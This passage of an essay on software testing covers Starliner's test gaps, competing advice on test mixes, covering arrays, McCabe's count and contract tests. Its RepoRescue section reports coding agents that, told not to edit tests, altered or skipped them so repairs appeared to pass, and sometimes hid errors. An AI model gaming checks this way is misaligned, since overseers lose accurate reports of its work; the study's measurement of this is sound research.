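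When Boeing tested this part of the software, the real controller was in New Mexico for an engine test, so engineers used an emulator in its place. The emulator also lacked the correct map. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers used it to rerun the sequence, identified the error and sent Starliner a correction before re-entry.

NASA and Boeing's joint review of Starliner's first test flight made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that one was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, which Boeing had not done before the first. According to BGR, the test should use as much real flight hardware as possible. Boeing and NASA later ran such a rehearsal for the second test flight. SciTechDaily says it began 26 hours before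 the simulated launch and continued through docking, undocking and landing.

A slightly longer joint simulation would have caught the first software fault, and a test with the real controller would have caught the second, so the team could have found both without testing the entire mission. But they would have had to know which tests mattered, and Mulholland said they hadn't recognised how important the timer was. A full run depends less on picking the right tests in advance.

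Even a full simulation might have missed the flight's third problem. Starliner had trouble connecting to NASA's communications satellites 37 times, which NASA attributed to radio interference. A laboratory test would have caught this only if someone had thought to reproduce the interference.

### How many tests of each kind

The usual advice for ordinary software is to write many small tests and few large ones. Google's *Testing Overview* recommends, as a very rough guideline, a mix of about 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests. Unit tests are fast and reliable, and a failure usually points to a small piece of code. Bender (2016), in *Testing on the Toilet*, warns that end-to-end tests are slower, are more likely to fail at random and take more work to maintain.

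These percentages are based on the number of tests, so they understate how much of the running time goes to large tests. Suppose a unit test takes 0.1 seconds, an integration test 5 seconds and an end-to-end test 2 minutes. In a set of 1,000 tests with Google's proportions, the 50 end-to-end tests would take 100 minutes of a total running time of 114 minutes.

Wacker (2015), in *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests*, accepts that end-to-end tests imitate real users better than other tests do, but argues that their slow feedback outweighs this advantage. One reader objected that a team had more than once skipped some end-to-end tests to save time and released a fault that those tests would have caught. Pirocanac (2021) recommends end-to-end tests for the most important things users do, such as placing an order, and considers integration tests as important as unit tests.

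In the shop, the unit tests for A and B matched their instructions, but there was no agreement about which currency unit to use. A new unit test could check that B accepts cents only after someone had settled on cents. Fowler's claim in *Test Pyramid* that any fault found by a high-level test also reveals a missing or incorrect unit test therefore isn't quite true of an integration gap.

Dodds (2019), in *Write tests. Not too many. Mostly integration*, would put most testing effort into integration tests. In his example, one component passes two values to another, which breaks without a third. Testing each component separately doesn't reveal this, and a test that replaces one with a mock gives no evidence that the two work together. Dodds also argues that better tools have reduced the effort larger tests take. He would still use mocks to avoid charging a credit card or sending an email during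 every test.

He disagrees with Google less than it appears from the percentages. Google classifies a test by the code it is meant to check, and its developers keep real dependencies in place when they can. Some of Google's unit tests therefore run several real parts together.

### Replacing integrated tests with contract tests

The software consultant J. B. Rainsberger takes a different position in The Code Whisperer's *Clearing Up the Integrated Tests Scam*. He uses "integrated test" for any test whose result depends on several interesting parts of a system. He argues that programmers who rely on such tests to find basic errors get less feedback about their code's design. The parts become more entangled and harder to test separately, so more faults escape, and the programmers add even more integrated tests.

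He replaces most of these with two kinds of smaller test. A collaboration test runs one part with stand-ins for its neighbours, and a contract test checks that a real neighbour behaves as the first part requires. The two have to match. If a stand-in returns 1999 in a collaboration test, a contract test must show that the real neighbour can return 1999. If a collaboration test checks that the part makes a certain call, a contract test must make that call to the real neighbour.

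The Code Whisperer's *Surely the Mars Rover Needed Integrated Tests Maybe Not* applies this method to a reader's story about a Mars lander. The parachute opened and slowed the lander sharply, and the detachment system mistook the jolt for a landing and released the parachute. Rainsberger wrote a simplified version of the software and worked through its contracts:

1. Opening the parachute makes the lander slow down.
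2. The accelerometer reports the sudden change to the detachment system.
3. The detachment system responds by releasing the parachute.
4. The parachute's contract allows release only after landing.

The third and fourth items conflict while the lander is still in the air. Rainsberger concluded, without running all the real parts together, that the detachment system also needed to know the altitude. However, he already knew from the reader's story what had gone wrong. The method also depends on someone writing the fourth item, that release is safe only after landing. Without it, the contracts would not have conflicted.

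Keeping the two sets of tests consistent is also difficult. The Code Whisperer's *Who Tests the Contract Tests?* describes tools that can compare names and types, but in 2020 Rainsberger knew of none that could check whether the tests agreed about behaviour, so he did this by hand. He also keeps a few integrated tests for other people's software, and he expects to write most customer tests, which check that the program solves the right problem, as end-to-end tests. In a later talk, *Beware the Integrated Tests Scam*, he acknowledged that integrated tests "aren't always a scam", though he still defended his general position in The Marco Show's *Are Integrated Tests a Scam?* (2026).

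Each approach relies on different conditions for correct parts to form a correct whole:

| Approach | What most of the tests check | What the approach relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Google: mostly unit tests | Each part meets its guarantee | A smaller number of integration tests is enough to show that the parts' assumptions match |
| Dodds: mostly integration tests | Parts meet each other's assumptions for the inputs tried | The parts also fit together for other inputs |
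| Rainsberger: collaboration and contract tests | The assumptions of each part match the guarantees of its neighbours | The contracts are complete, and parts affect each other only through them |

None of the three shows that the guarantees together achieve the original goal, so all of them keep some end-to-end tests. The recommended proportions come from experience, and none of these writers reports an experiment comparing different mixes. The right mix probably depends on how precise the contracts are and how many resources it takes to run the real parts.

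### How the number of connections affects the risk

Ten parts have 45 possible pairs. If each pair has an independent 99% chance of working together, the chance that all of them work is

0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.64.

If the parts form a chain, in which each passes its output only to the next, there are nine connections and the chance is

0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91.

Most programs are between these two cases. In *Larger Testing*, Graves describes a simple social network with 14 elements, including two groups of users. The elements form 91 possible pairs but have only 14 connections. Under the same 99% assumption, the chance that everything works would be 87% with 14 connections and 40% if all 91 pairs were connected.

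These calculations assume that faults are independent, but one misunderstanding can break several connections at once. Without that assumption, if each of 45 pairs works 99% of the time, the chance that all of them work could be anywhere from 55% (if no two pairs ever fail together) to 99% (if all the pairs always fail together). The calculations also ignore faults that appear only when three or more parts are combined.

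If failures are independent, a 99% chance that all 45 pairs work requires each pair to have no more than about a 1 in 4,500 chance of failing. With nine connections, each could have about a 1 in 900 chance of failing. Reducing the number of connections can therefore help as much as testing them more thoroughly.

### How many combinations to test

Programs also have settings that can interact. NIST (2019), the American standards institute, gives the example of ten settings that can each be on or off, which makes 1,024 combinations. Six tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four ways (both on, both off, and each on without the other):

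| Test | Settings that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

This works because each setting is on in a different three of the last five tests. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so any two settings are both on in at least one test. The groups also differ, so each setting is on in at least one test where the other is off. Both are off in the first test.

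Such a set of tests is called a covering array. An example in LogiGear Magazine uses 13 tests to cover every combination of three settings out of ten.

These small sets can catch many faults because most failures seem to depend on only a few conditions. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single value, such as a file name that was too long, and another 30% on a combination of two. Almost 90% depended on three values or fewer.

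The proportions could easily differ in other programs. A covering array also guarantees only that a combination runs, so the test still has to detect a wrong result. And the array doesn't cover the order of events, which mattered in the example of the shop's outdated cached price.

### McCabe's count of integration tests

The software engineer Thomas McCabe developed another way to limit the number of tests. As McCabe explains it, integration testing should cover each decision that affects which parts call one another. The count adds up the following:

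- A call that always happens adds 0.
- A call that may or may not happen adds 1.
- A choice between *n* parts adds *n* − 1.
- A call that happens once or more adds 1.

The number of tests needed is at most the total plus one. Suppose the shop always calls its tax function, may call a coupon function, chooses one of three delivery companies, and sends one or more invoices. The total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so five tests are enough:

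1. No coupon, the first delivery company and one invoice
2. The same, with a coupon
3. The same as test 1, with the second delivery company
4. The same as test 1, with the third delivery company
5. The same as test 1, with several invoices

Changing one decision at a time can reveal faults that otherwise cancel out. McCabe describes code in which one decision wrongly adds 1 to a value and another subtracts 1. Two tests, one with both decisions true and one with both false, would run every branch and leave the value correct. A third test with only one decision true would expose the error.

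But the five tests for the shop don't try a coupon with the second delivery company. Covering every pair of choices would take six tests, and covering every combination would take 12. McCabe's method also counts only the calls in the code. In the SAM pipeline, nobody had written the call that would give Claude Code its task, so the count would not have included it.

### How many successful runs are enough

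If the assembled program fails on 1% of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. A team that sees no failures in 299 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

If one run fails, the team needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

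The runs have to resemble a random sample of real use, and the test has to recognise every failure. Placing the same order 299 times doesn't count, because a program without random behaviour would usually give the same result every time. If the program changes, the earlier runs become weaker evidence about the new version.

For a 2-minute test, 299 runs take about 10 hours. For a 25-hour simulation like Starliner's, they would take 311 days if run one at a time. By the same calculation, one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%. A few end-to-end tests therefore measure rare faults poorly, but they can find faults that happen every time. A single run would have exposed Starliner's timer error for this reason.

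### What end-to-end checks miss

If a fault affects one order in 10,000, a final test of 299 random orders has only about a 3% chance of including it. A test of a single part can create the rare condition deliberately, for example by using a mock bank that doesn't respond in time. Without single-part tests, the final test would almost never find some faults.

A failed end-to-end test also gives little information about where the fault is. If no invoice arrives, the problem could be in A, B, C, the mail service, a setting or the test. Graves adds that large tests often cover the work of several teams, so it may be unclear who should investigate. Tests through a user interface can also fail because a button moved, even though the program still works.

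Random failures make large sets of tests harder to use. If each of 50 end-to-end tests has an independent 1% chance of failing on a correct program, all 50 will pass only about 61% of the time. Teams may then start to ignore failures, including real ones.

Graves still sees reasons to keep some large tests. Stand-ins can be wrong, some problems appear only under heavy use, and users do things that programmers didn't expect. Unit tests also don't check the live system's settings, and changes to those settings are the leading cause of major outages at Google.

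### When the final test passes but the program doesn't work

In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how far a passing final test can be trusted when agents repair old software. They collected 193 Python and 122 Java projects that had once worked but failed with newer versions of the languages or libraries. Agents had to repair the code until each project's original tests passed, and were told not to edit those tests.

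Four models running in Claude Code appeared to rescue between 37% and 51% of the Python projects. When Lin and colleagues undid the agents' changes to the tests, that range fell to between 20% and 24%. The rate for GPT-5.2 in Codex fell only from 51.8% to 49.7%. These models are now old, so the rates don't describe current agents.

About 90% of the forbidden edits were plausible updates to the tests, such as replacing an obsolete testing tool. The other 10% bypassed the check directly, for example by skipping a test or weakening what it required. A coordinator who saw only that the tests passed would not have known about the edits.

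Scoring agents after undoing their test edits also underestimated what some of them could do. Kimi K2.5 rescued 22.8% of projects by that measure, but 41.5% in another run where the software blocked it from editing tests. Without that shortcut, it often found a real repair, so protecting the final test can improve the agent's work as well as the accuracy of the measurement.

The original tests were incomplete too. Lin and colleagues took 34 abandoned Python projects whose tests passed after a repair and checked them in three ways. They looked at whether the repair addressed the actual problem, used each project for realistic tasks, and searched for faults near the changed code:

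| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| The repair was irrelevant or unnecessary | 5 |
| The project failed in realistic use | 7 |
| It worked, but the repair had introduced a fault | 5 |
| It worked, but had a fault that the repair didn't cause | 5 |
| It worked, and they found no such faults | 12 |

Of the 34 projects, 22 (65%) worked in realistic use and 12 (35%) passed every check. The 35% figure is a harsh measure of the agents, because five projects had faults that came from elsewhere. Counting those five as successful repairs raises the total to 17, or half. With only 34 projects, all these percentages are uncertain.

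Some projects failed because a clean installation left out data they needed, or because the original tests had never covered the broken feature. The agents introduced faults, including code that hid errors instead of reporting them.

Tests can miss faults in how programs work together. PyCG, a tool that maps which functions in a program call one another, crashed on startup because it relied on a module that was no longer available. Fixing this exposed a second crash, caused by the way PyCG and newer versions of Python loaded modules. PyCG's 29 unit tests never triggered the second crash, but the researchers found it by using PyCG through a wrapper that makes it available to AI agents. GPT-5.2 repaired both faults. Scalpel, which depends on PyCG, then needed a two-line change of its own.

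The original tests did catch some repairs that didn't fit together. In a project called flexx, agents had to update its scheduling, its network connection and the link between its Python and JavaScript code. Claude Code systems often made correct changes to one piece that broke another or left it outdated. GPT-5.2 passed all 14 projects that needed this kind of coordinated change, while no Claude Code system passed more than two. However, Lin and colleagues judged difficulty from successful repairs, so this group excludes projects that no system repaired, and its results probably look better than they should.

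### Which checks can shrink

Better contracts can replace some tests of the whole, depending on what each test is for:

| What a test checks | What better contracts can replace | What has to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each part meets its guarantee | Many unit tests, if there is a proof | Tests of whatever the proof leaves out |
| Neighbouring parts fit together | Many integration tests, if a program can compare the contracts | Tests of behaviour that the contracts don't describe |
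| Parts don't interfere | Some tests of shared data, if the contracts control who can change it | Runs with realistic amounts of work |
| The outside world behaves as expected | Few tests, because a contract can only record the expectation | Runs with the real services and settings |
| The result meets its original purpose | Tests that only repeat what the contracts already guarantee | At least one test of each important purpose |

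The largest reduction in testing is in the second row. If every pair among ten parts could interact, a team might need 45 or more integration tests. With precise contracts, a verifier such as Dafny could check all the connections without running the program. The team would still have to test any assumptions that the contracts omit, such as a limit on memory.

Assumptions about the outside world are different because the team doesn't control whether they hold. The mail service's owner can rename a field regardless of the contract, so the team has to test against the real service at least once, and again when either side changes. Starliner had a similar problem because its software matched the emulator but not the real controller.

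A proof can show that the parts achieve a written goal, but it can't show that the goal is what the user wanted. Someone therefore has to compare the finished result with the original request. The agents that wrote the parts shouldn't be able to edit this check, and they shouldn't design it either, since they could repeat their own misreading of the request.

With good contracts, the number of end-to-end tests can depend mainly on what users need to do, not on how many parts there are. A shop with ten parts might need only four end-to-end tests, one each for placing an order, paying, cancelling and getting a refund. Adding an eleventh part wouldn't require another test unless it gave users something new to do or depended on a new outside service.

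Even with better contracts, it still takes 299 runs to show by testing alone that the failure rate is below 1%. Such contracts can make a low rate more plausible, and a proof may make those runs unnecessary for some faults.

Some end-to-end checks can also run every time someone uses the program, as the file checksum does. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of banks, whose audits can catch both a withdrawal from the wrong account and an error in the underlying database. The shop could similarly compare each invoice with the original order and hold any whose total isn't the listed price plus 20%. This would stop a bill for 2,398.80 euros even if the fault affected only one order in 10,000. The comparison would need its own copy of the tax rule, because using B's tax function would repeat any mistake in it.
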